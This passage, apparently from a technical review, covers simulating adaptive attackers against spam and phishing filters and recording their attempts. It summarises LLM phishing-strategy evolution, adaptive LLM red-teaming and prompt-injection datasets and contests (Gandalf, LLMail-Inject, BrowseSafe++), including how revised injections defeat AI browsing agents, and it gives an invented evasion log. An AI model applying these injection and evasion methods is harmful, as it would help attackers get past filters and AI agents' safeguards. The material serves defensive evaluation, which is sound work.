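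*Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* combines a language model with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly selects and recombines the best candidates. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, plays both the phisher and the victim. Each of the 30 rounds has 15 strategies, written as plain-English instructions, and the phisher writes three messages from each strategy. The victim rates how likely it is to click on the link, from 1 to 10.

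The three best strategies carry over unchanged. Nine new ones each combine two existing strategies, and three more each add a psychological theory drawn at random from a list of 250. A strategy's chance of being chosen as a parent is proportional to 1.4 raised to the power of its average rating, so a strategy rated 7 is about twice as likely to be chosen as one rated 5.

Against a victim with no knowledge of phishing, the median strategy's rating rose from about 4.6 in the first round to 7.0 in the last. In another version, the researchers gave the victim official British advice on spotting scams, which warns about signs such as urgency and scarcity. Ratings rose more slowly, and the successful strategies adapted to the advice without being scripted to, avoiding those signs and relying on curiosity and other people's approval.

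In a third version, the victim also learned. After each round, its instructions were updated to include a summary of the techniques used in the ten most persuasive messages. This produced the falls and recoveries in ratings described earlier.

The same loop could test a spam filter if the filter's verdict replaced the victim's rating. The findings are harder to transfer, because the strategies differ in their psychological appeal, not in how they alter words, and the simulation has no filter between the phisher and the victim. Llama also plays both roles, so the phisher may be learning what persuades Llama, which could be quite different from what persuades people. A typical strategy in the last round included an instruction to emphasise "system justification bias", which the researchers concede may not mean much.

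### How hard the filter should be to beat

A simulated attacker can learn which tactic is better only if some tactics work better than others. Luo ran into this problem when testing malicious software in a network of isolated virtual machines. A defending program could find and kill the software, and Luo judged each variant by how long it survived and which tasks it completed. In one round with ordinary rule-based detection, all 12 combinations of variant and defence level survived without an alert. In the next, the defender searched for suspicious processes every 90 seconds and periodically swept the disk, and none of the nine variants survived. No variant gained a lasting advantage in either round.

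Luo then postponed the disk sweep and let the variants change settings they previously couldn't. In a later round, one of eight variants survived all three of its ten-minute runs and another survived two. The most successful one used irregular timing and installed itself in an ordinary folder instead of a hidden one.

Luo seems to give blind selection too much credit for finding this combination. The eight variants look like a planned comparison, and the winner combined the changes that Luo had just made possible. Luo also adjusted the defence between rounds, so the sequence doesn't show what would happen if both sides adapted on their own. The experiment is still a useful example of how much the defence's strength affects whether an attacker can adapt at all.

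A good spam filter creates the same difficulty. If it catches 99.3% of spam, as the best commercial products do, an attacker with 100 attempts per round has about an even chance of getting nothing through. The attacker would then have to guess which family to try next. Allowing more attempts per round solves this and is realistic, since spammers send millions of messages. Weakening the filter until the attacker succeeds would also solve it, but the tester would be partly deciding the result in advance.

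### Attackers that lose variety

An attacker that trains on its own successes can gradually lose its other tactics. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) studied a language model learning to write prompts that make a second model answer harmful requests. In each of 24 iterations, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 requests. A third model judged whether each prompt worked, and the attacker was rewarded only for success.

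Tava measured variety as the average distance between prompts for the same request, using numerical representations of their content. The table gives this distance as a share of its value before training.

| Version | After 12 iterations | After 24 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender both learn | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Defender never changes | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Both learn, attacker at half the learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 |

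By the last four iterations, more than four-fifths of the attacker's prompts in the first version began with the same four words. The attacker had almost abandoned other openings, although in the last six iterations they still worked 52% of the time, nearly as often as the most common one (62%).

According to Tava, the narrowing probably comes from rewarding success but not variety, though Tava didn't test a different reward. Each version also ran only once, so the differences between versions may be partly chance. The first two versions had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet they already differed noticeably by the end of them. The loss of variety itself is harder to dismiss as chance because it was at least 29% in all three versions.

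Something similar could invalidate a spam simulation. After a long run of success with misspellings, an attacker trained this way might hardly ever produce a synonym. When the operator installed a normaliser, the attacker would keep failing because it had lost the ability to switch, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the defence had beaten a switching attacker.

Misspellings were the best choice in the first round of the invented run, and spammers also repeat what works, so a simulated attacker can stick to one family as long as it remains able to switch. The easiest way to ensure this is to keep a separate editing program for each family, so that training can change how often the attacker uses a family but can't erase it. Random exploration or a reward for novelty can also help. The phishing simulation kept adding random theories, and the average distance between one round's strategies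 and the next tended to grow. But an attacker that spends half its attempts on hopeless methods will look weaker than a real spammer.

A single attacker also represents spammers poorly, because many of them keep using old tricks for years. A simulation could include some attackers who never switch, some who follow a bandit rule and a few who use a language model. Most of the spam available to the defender for retraining would then still use the old tricks.

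### Trying the switch on a spam filter

None of these experiments lets an attacker choose between character changes and word substitution while an operator updates a spam filter over several rounds, and neither do the spam-filter tests by Salman, Hotoğlu, Chen and their colleagues. Someone may well have run such an experiment, since research on evasion is scattered across several fields, but the best-known tests of spam filters don't include one.

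The catch rates measured by Salman and colleagues give a rough idea of what the first switch might look like. Against the original BERT, the attacker's best option is to use letters from other scripts, which gets 58.7% of messages through. Suppose the operator then adds a perfect normaliser that undoes every change to letters and character codes. The attacker's best option is now word substitution, which gets only 2.8% through, so switching hardly helps.

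The same defence would be almost useless with their support vector machine, which counts words, even though it would work very well with the other filter. The attacker's best option gets 89.5% of messages through before the normaliser is added, and word substitution still gets 86.5% through afterwards.

These figures come from messages that the researchers altered in advance, so an attacker who responded to each filter might do better, especially against BERT. Salman and colleagues have published the code for their attacks, so much of the software for testing such an attacker already exists. The tester would still have to generate new messages against each updated filter and have people check that the messages make sense.

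## How to record and score an attacker's sequence of attempts

A simulated attacker may make thousands of attempts against several versions of a filter. If the tester saves only the final catch rates, nobody can check when the attacker switched tactics or what it had learned by then. A full trajectory records the attempts, the filter's responses and the operator's changes in the order they happened.

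### What to write down for each attempt

| Field | What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | The message before any changes | Shows how far the attacker has moved from it |
| Altered text | The exact characters sent, including invisible ones | Lets others check the family label and whether people can read the message |
| Family | The kind of change, or several if the attacker combined them | Gives a catch rate for each family |
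| Filter version | The rules, weights, threshold and false positive rate at the time | Separates changes in the filter from changes in the attacker |
| Feedback | What the attacker could see, and when | Helps explain the next attempt |
| Response | "Blocked" or "delivered" | Gives the outcome |
| Cost | New edits, plus any price per attempt | Shows how hard the attacker had to work |
| Time | When the attacker sent the message | Preserves the order and shows delays |
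| Previous attempt | The attempt that the attacker edited to make this one | Distinguishes a small revision from a fresh start |

Each change to the filter needs its own log entry. The tester can also save the filter's exact score, but should mark it as hidden if the attacker saw only the verdict. Otherwise, someone who later fits an attacker model to the log might give the model information the original attacker never had.

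The filter version is easy to overlook when recording attempts. For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected attacks through an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. For about three weeks, a bug left a second, incorrect password in the instructions for one level. They believe this made little difference, but they didn't investigate. A version number or date recorded with each attack can separate those made before the fix from those made after it, which the level's name alone can't do.

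### A short log

In the invented log below, a sender tries to get the prize message past the toy filter from the first section, which blocks any message scoring above 4.6. Filter A is the original. On Tuesday the operator adds a normaliser to make filter B. On Wednesday the operator retrains filter B on recent spam to make filter C, in which "collect" and "award" count as heavily as "claim" and "prize". The sender sees only whether each message arrived.

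| No. | Time | Filter | Based on | Family | Text sent | New edits | Hidden score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 9:00 | A | – | None | Claim your free prize today | 0 | 7.4 | Blocked |
| 2 | Mon 9:10 | A | 1 | Character | Claim your frree prize today | 1 | 5.8 | Blocked |
| 3 | Mon 9:20 | A | 1 | Character | Claim your free prizze today | 1 | 4.0 | Delivered |
| 4 | Tue 9:00 | B | 3 | Character | Claim your free prizze today | 0 | 7.4 | Blocked |
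| 5 | Tue 9:10 | B | 1 | Character | Claim your free przie today | 1 | 7.4 | Blocked |
| 6 | Tue 9:20 | B | 1 | Substitution | Claim your free award today | 1 | 4.7 | Blocked |
| 7 | Tue 9:30 | B | 6 | Substitution | Collect your free award today | 1 | 2.4 | Delivered |
| 8 | Wed 9:00 | C | 7 | Substitution | Collect your free award today | 0 | 7.4 | Blocked |
| 9 | Wed 9:10 | C | 1 | Insertion | Claim your free prize today meeting | 1 | 5.1 | Blocked |
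| 10 | Wed 9:20 | C | 9 | Insertion | Claim your free prize today meeting Thursday | 1 | 3.7 | Delivered |

After the normaliser appeared, the sender tried one more misspelling before switching to synonyms. The first synonym narrowly failed, and the sender added a second.

If the tester kept only the successful attacks, the log would contain only attempts 3, 7 and 10, which could have come from three unrelated senders. Without the blocked messages, nobody could calculate a catch rate or see that misspellings stopped working on Tuesday, which is the main evidence that the sender switched tactics in response to the filter.

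An operator's records tend to have the opposite gap, because they contain mainly the attacks that somebody noticed. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built 32,187 test cases from prompt injections found on real websites. It started with pages that a classifier or a list of suspicious patterns had flagged, so an injection that got past both could not enter the collection. A simulation can avoid this gap because the tester sends every message and knows what happened to it.

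### What existing collections keep

Archives of old spam preserve little of a spammer's sequence of attempts. Guerra and colleagues ran dated releases of SpamAssassin on one such archive. They knew exactly which rules each release contained and roughly when each message was sent, but not what its sender had tried before or had learned.

Collections of computer-generated attacks are tidier but can lose the order of attempts completely. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used twelve attack programs to alter film reviews, tweets and online comments until a classifier misjudged them. The classifiers were versions of BERT and two similar models, each trained to detect either sentiment or abuse. The collection contains 1,504,607 attacks, and each record gives the original and altered text, the attack program and how long the attack took. The researchers built it for training programs to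 recognize attacks, and it would serve that purpose very well.

TCAB is much less useful for studying how attackers switch tactics. Each attack program could query the classifier up to 500 times per text, but TCAB keeps only the final version, and only if it succeeded. It therefore omits the 34% to 39% of cases, depending on the type of model, in which the programs failed. A user can group attacks on the same original text, but they came from separate programs and don't form a sequence.

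Logs from public contests are closer to a trajectory. In LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft contest, participants wrote emails meant to make an AI email assistant take an action its user hadn't requested. The organisers released 208,095 different submissions from 839 participants, including the failures. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024), participants signed in as teams, so each submission belongs to a known attacker. They also knew in general terms which defences they faced, including a combination of several, whereas a spammer would usually have to guess.

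The Gandalf data contain 279,675 prompts. The paper's main text reports 36,286 sessions and 15,448 users, while an appendix reports 36,239 and 15,402. A session covers one player's attempts at one level, and ends when the player finds the password or gives up. Each level has a different defence, such as a block on certain words or a second language model that checks the conversation, so the defence changes only when the player moves to another level. A short description of each level hints at its defence.

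Pfister and colleagues also sorted the prompts by type of attack and gave players three of the levels in random order. Their data could therefore show whether players change tactics differently after facing a word filter than after facing a language model. That is probably the closest match in these collections to spammers' switch from misspellings to synonyms.

In *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, teams first built defences to protect a secret and then attacked other teams' defences. The organisers published more than 137,000 attack conversations, each with several turns. Attackers got past every defence at least once.

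BrowseSafe-Adapt, the attack program in *BrowseSafe++*, keeps an archive to guide its search. It starts with a recorded prompt injection and revises it up to 63 times to attack an AI agent that browses the web. The archive groups the tested versions by attack strategy and by which part of the attacker's goal they failed to achieve. The program favours groups whose best version came close to success and gives a bonus to groups it has rarely tried. Within a group, it usually builds on its latest attempts, but occasionally it restarts from the original and the best versions so far.

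A spam simulation could borrow the idea of recording why an attempt failed. "Blocked", "delivered without its link" and "delivered but unreadable" need different fixes, and an attacker that records them all as "failed" may abandon a promising tactic. However, grouping attempts only by why they failed would hide when the attacker changed strategy, so each version would still need a timestamp and a reference to the previous version.

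| Collection | Failed attempts | Order of attempts | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam archive and dated filter releases | Not identified | By date, but not by sender | Every release |
| TCAB | Left out | Lost | Known, never changes |
| LLMail-Inject | Kept | By team | Known, several versions |
| Gandalf the Red | Kept | Within each session | Known, changes between levels |
| BrowseSafe-Adapt's archive | Kept | Partly, within each group | One agent per search |

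These contests also have fewer independent attackers than submissions. LLMail-Inject's participants made about 248 different submissions each on average, and many were probably small revisions of one another. When calculating error margins, a tester should treat each attacker, not each attempt, as one observation.

### Replaying a log against a new filter

A recorded trajectory becomes a static benchmark when someone runs it against a different filter. The attacker chose each message after seeing how the original filter responded, and would have chosen differently if the responses had been different.

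Suppose a developer tests filter D by replaying the ten messages in the log. D is the toy filter, except that it also counts "award" as "prize" and "collect" as "claim". It doesn't correct spelling. D blocks six messages, including all three attempts with synonyms, and lets through attempts 3, 4, 5 and 10.

A live sender would do much better against D. The first two attempts would fail, then "prizze" would get through, as before. Because "prizze" would keep working, the sender would have no reason to try anything else. D would block only two of the ten attempts, a catch rate of 20%. Its catch rate in the replay is 60% because the replay also counts blocked synonyms that a live sender would not have sent.

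The error can be worse when the defender has already seen the log. After the first LLMail-Inject contest, Microsoft opened a second round with improved defences, including a blocklist built from the earlier submissions (Microsoft, *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject*, 2025). Replaying those submissions would mostly have tested whether the blocklist matched its own entries, so inviting people to attack again was a much better test.

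*BrowseSafe++* gives the clearest figures for the gap between recorded and revised injections. On 1,024 tasks, the recorded injections succeeded against seven AI agents 0.49% to 4.00% of the time. After BrowseSafe-Adapt revised them, they succeeded 30.66% to 95.41% of the time.

Some of that gap may come from having 64 attempts instead of one. The recorded injections worked on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 4.00% of the time. If 64 different injections each had an independent 4.00% chance, at least one would work 93% of the time, close to the 93.55% that the adapted attacks reached. But the same calculation gives 32% for Kimi K2, where the adapted attacks reached 95.41%, and 73% for Claude Sonnet 5, where they reached 30.66%. This check is crude because attempts on the same task clearly aren't independent. Chen and colleagues could have measured this effect directly by replaying 64 different recorded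 injections on each task.

An operator can still use replay to check that an update hasn't let old attacks back in, as may have happened when SpamAssassin dropped 253 rules. Any readable spam that gets through in a replay is also a real failure of the filter, whatever the original sender would have done next.

A replay is a fair test of the live contest until the new filter's response differs from the old one's. Until then, the attacker has the same history and would choose the same next message, or choose it with the same probability. Filter D gives the recorded responses to attempts 1 to 3, so the sender would still have made attempt 4. D delivers that message, which the old filter blocked, so the rest of the log no longer applies. A simulated attacker could take over from there, using the first four attempts as its history.

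Researchers can also use recorded messages to test whether different defences catch the same attacks. Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt from each session and submitted it to the defences of the three middle levels. Only 14.5% of the prompts were blocked by all three, so combining the defences could stop many attacks that a single one would miss. The figure is a poor measure of each defence's strength, because many of these prompts had just beaten one of them.

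Another test used the recorded sessions to estimate what would happen if the game shut players out after three blocked prompts. With the combined defence, the lockout would have stopped 75% of the attacks that had escaped all the ordinary defences. The estimate requires knowing the order of the attempts, and it assumes that players wouldn't change their behaviour. A player who knew about the limit might take fewer risks, and a spammer could continue from a new address.

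### Holding the false positive rate fixed

The simulation keeps the false positive rate below a limit, but scores are comparable only if every filter version has the same rate. Otherwise, an operator could lower filter B's threshold from 4.6 to 2, block "Collect your free award today" and appear to have countered the spammer's switch to synonyms.

A tester could set each version's threshold so that the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of fresh legitimate messages. Doing this accurately takes a large sample, because five errors in 1,000 messages are consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 1.2%, while 50 errors in 10,000 narrow the range to about 0.4% to 0.7%.

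The choice of legitimate messages also affects the measured rate of wrongly blocked mail. With GPT-4, Gandalf's combined defence wrongly refused 1.9% of ordinary requests, but 26.3% of a small set that the researchers had written to look suspicious, such as a question about how to spell a word backwards. A spam test could use bank notices and shop newsletters in the same way. If the test leaves them out, it may seem that the filter's threshold could be lowered a lot without blocking much legitimate mail.

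Pfister and colleagues handle the trade-off between security and usability by adding a score for each, with adjustable weights. This is reasonable for an operator who knows how harmful each kind of error is. A fixed false positive rate is easier to interpret when comparing filters, because it doesn't require people to agree on weights first.

### Attempts and cost until the first success

The simplest score for a sequence is the number of attempts until a message first gets through. The total number of new edits across those attempts measures the sender's effort. To count the changes in the successful message, the tester can follow the "Based on" column back to the original message and add up the edits.

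| Score | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts up to the first delivery | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| New edits up to the first delivery | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Edits in the delivered message | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The sender abandoned misspellings after two blocks on Tuesday, but abandoned synonyms after only one on Wednesday. This loss of patience made the retrained filter look easier to beat by the first two scores. These scores depend on the attacker as well as the filter, so a comparison needs many runs with the same kind of attacker.

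A tester should report the share of attackers who never succeed alongside the average number of attempts, because the average can leave them out. Pfister and colleagues define "attacks per exploit" as the average number of attempts made by successful players only. When GPT-4 had detailed instructions to protect the password in an open-ended chat, this average was 33.9, but 93% of players who tried gave up without succeeding. When the combined defence used GPT-4o-mini, nobody succeeded, so the average can't be calculated for one of the strongest defences in the study.

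That share can also be misleading. In a version of the game about summarising text, 80% of players failed against GPT-3.5 with detailed instructions, but only 58% failed against the combined defence, which included detailed instructions and two further checks. Adding checks can hardly have made the password easier to extract. Probably, only players who had beaten all three middle levels reached the combined defence, so the weaker players were already gone. The same thing would happen in a spam simulation if attackers dropped out after an update and the tester scored only those who remained.

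### Catch rates before and after a switch

The ten-row log is too short to give useful catch rates. The filters blocked seven of its ten messages, but that 70% mixes three filter versions, three families and one unchanged message. An attacker's attempts are also a poor sample, because the attacker stops using families that seem to fail and may never try others.

The tester can fill the gap by sending the same 100 spam messages from each family to every filter version, without telling the attacker the results. Suppose the catch rates this adds to the log match those of the invented run in the previous section, all at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

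| Catch rate (%) | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character changes | 40 | 95 | 95 |
| Word substitution | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Word insertion | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Worst family | 40 | 60 | 70 |

The worst-family catch rate is the lowest catch rate in each column. It is a cautious summary for an operator who expects senders to find the most effective of the listed tactics, but a sender who chooses the best family for each message could evade the filter more often than this rate suggests.

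The loss after a switch is the drop in the catch rate when the attacker changes families and the filter stays the same. Filter B catches 95% of messages with character changes and 60% of those with synonyms, so the loss is 35 percentage points.

Recovery is the part of the catch rate that the operator regains after an update. The tester should measure it twice, first against the attacker's current family and again after the attacker has had time to respond. For example, retraining raises the catch rate for synonyms from 60% to 90%, a recovery of 30 points. When the sender switches to word insertion, the catch rate falls to 70%, leaving a recovery of 10 points. Measuring only before the switch would overstate the update's lasting benefit.

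With 100 messages, a ten-point difference could be due to chance. The tester would need several hundred messages, preferably the same ones for each filter, to be reasonably confident that the lasting recovery was real.

### The minimal evasion cost

The number of edits in a delivered message depends on how well the attacker searched. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, a paper from March, remove that dependence by calculating the cheapest change that would work. In the notation of the evasion problem described earlier, where *g* is the filter and −1 means that it accepts the message, the minimal evasion cost is:

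$$\text{MEC}(x)=\min_{x'}\{\,c(x,x') : g(x')=-1\,\}$$

They studied phishing websites instead of messages. Each site is described by 30 features, such as the age of its domain and the addresses its links lead to, and each feature is marked as typical of phishing, unclear or typical of a legitimate site. The attacker can only make features look more legitimate. Moving a feature one step costs 1 unit if a phisher could change it within a day, as with the security certificate, and 4 units if the change would take weeks, as with the site's traffic.

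The calculation tries combinations of changes in order of cost, starting with the cheapest. The first combination that the filter accepts gives the minimal cost. If nothing works within 18 units, the cost counts as infinite. The researchers also report a survival rate, which is the share of detected phishing sites that an attacker with budget *B* can't get past the filter:

$$S(B)=\Pr(\text{MEC}(x)>B)$$

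Four common types of classifier were compared, with accuracies between 92.7% and 96.5%. On 300 phishing sites that all four had detected, the median minimal cost of evasion was 2 units for each classifier. Only about a quarter of the sites were still detected when the attacker had a budget of 2, and 2% or 3% when the budget was 4. Most of the changes involved the same few low-cost features, so choosing a more accurate classifier made little difference while those features stayed easy to change.

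In another version, the classifiers used only eight features, most of them hard to change, and the phisher could not make the hardest ones look fully legitimate. Three of the four classifiers resisted every attack within the budget on 17% to 19% of the sites. The median for the remaining sites was still 2, because the phisher could still change the certificate easily. The median alone would not show this improvement, which is a good reason to publish the survival rate as well.

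The costs are the researchers' estimates, and doubling the low ones doubled the median to 4. The absolute numbers therefore mean little, but the comparison between filters is more reliable. The researchers also changed only feature values in a table and did not rebuild the websites to check that they could still fool a visitor.

The measure is a useful second check on the invented log. As in the earlier example, the normaliser raises the minimum number of edits needed to evade the filter from one to two. The minimum is still two against filter C, because retraining blocked the message the sender was using, but another message with two edits would also have evaded the filter.

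However, the minimal cost assumes that the attacker finds the best change, and it doesn't count the failed attempts that come first. Allagan and colleagues also tried simpler attackers with a limited number of queries. With 50 queries and classifiers that used all 30 features, the share of sites surviving a budget of 2 was at most eight points higher than against an attacker who finds the best change. Text offers far more possible changes than 30 features with three values each, so the gap could be much larger for a spam filter. A tester should therefore report both the minimal cost and the number of attempts that simulated attackers needed.

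### Errors in the labels

If a simulation uses a separate program for each family, researchers know the right label for every message. Labels are much less certain if people wrote the attacks or a language model rewrote the whole text. For example, Ke and colleagues may have counted some unrelated short words as misspellings.

Automatic labelling doesn't solve the problem yet. The best classifiers that Asthana and colleagues trained on TCAB correctly labelled texts as attacked or not about 92% of the time. They identified the right attack program about 67% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Identifying the family should be easier, since several of the programs make similar changes, but even occasional errors affect the scores.

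Suppose one in five messages labelled "synonym" in the test of filter B is really a misspelling. The measured catch rate for synonyms is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%, instead of 60%. Mixing up the families makes the filter look better than it is on the family it catches least often. Saving the exact text lets others correct the labels later, or define the families differently for a filter that processes text in another way.

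The label "successful" also needs checking, because an attack can change a text's meaning. When people rated 5,581 of TCAB's altered texts, about 81% of the abusive comments were still abusive, but only about half of the texts from the sentiment collections still expressed the original opinion. One attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", which a classifier would be right to call positive. A spam log should record separately whether the filter let a message through and whether people still understood the offer.

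### Privacy and misuse of published logs

Simulated spam can use invented names and addresses, but real logs may contain personal data. Pfister and colleagues scanned their prompts for details such as email addresses and phone numbers. The scan flagged about 700 prompts, a language model narrowed these to 78, and a manual check confirmed 33, which they removed. They didn't scan for people's names because players often invented characters who couldn't be reliably distinguished from real people. An email log would be harder to clean because it would contain recipients' names throughout, and the legitimate mail needed to measure false positives is even more private.

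Chen and colleagues kept each prompt injection unchanged but rewrote the page around it with fictional names, brands and addresses. They also discarded injections that contained private information about other people. This approach would suit spam, where the sender's wording is of most interest. But replacing a name or link can change a filter's verdict, so the tester should run the filter again on the cleaned message and publish both responses.

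A detailed log also shows how to beat a particular filter. A spammer could learn from the invented log that misspellings had stopped working by Tuesday and which two synonyms to try next. The Gandalf data's licence prohibits attacks on systems without their owners' consent, which may deter researchers and companies but probably won't deter criminals.

Leaving out the filter's name and version would make a published log less dangerous, but also less useful. For a commercial filter, it's better to delay publishing the log until the operator has fixed the weaknesses. Logs of attacks on an open-source filter with published attack programs carry less risk, because spammers could produce them themselves.

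A published log eventually becomes unreliable as a test, because developers can train their filters on it. Asthana and colleagues released most of TCAB but made its test set available only on request. A tester could likewise withhold some complete trajectories and share them only on request. Withholding random attempts from each trajectory would not work, because the published attempts could include a message almost identical to a withheld one.
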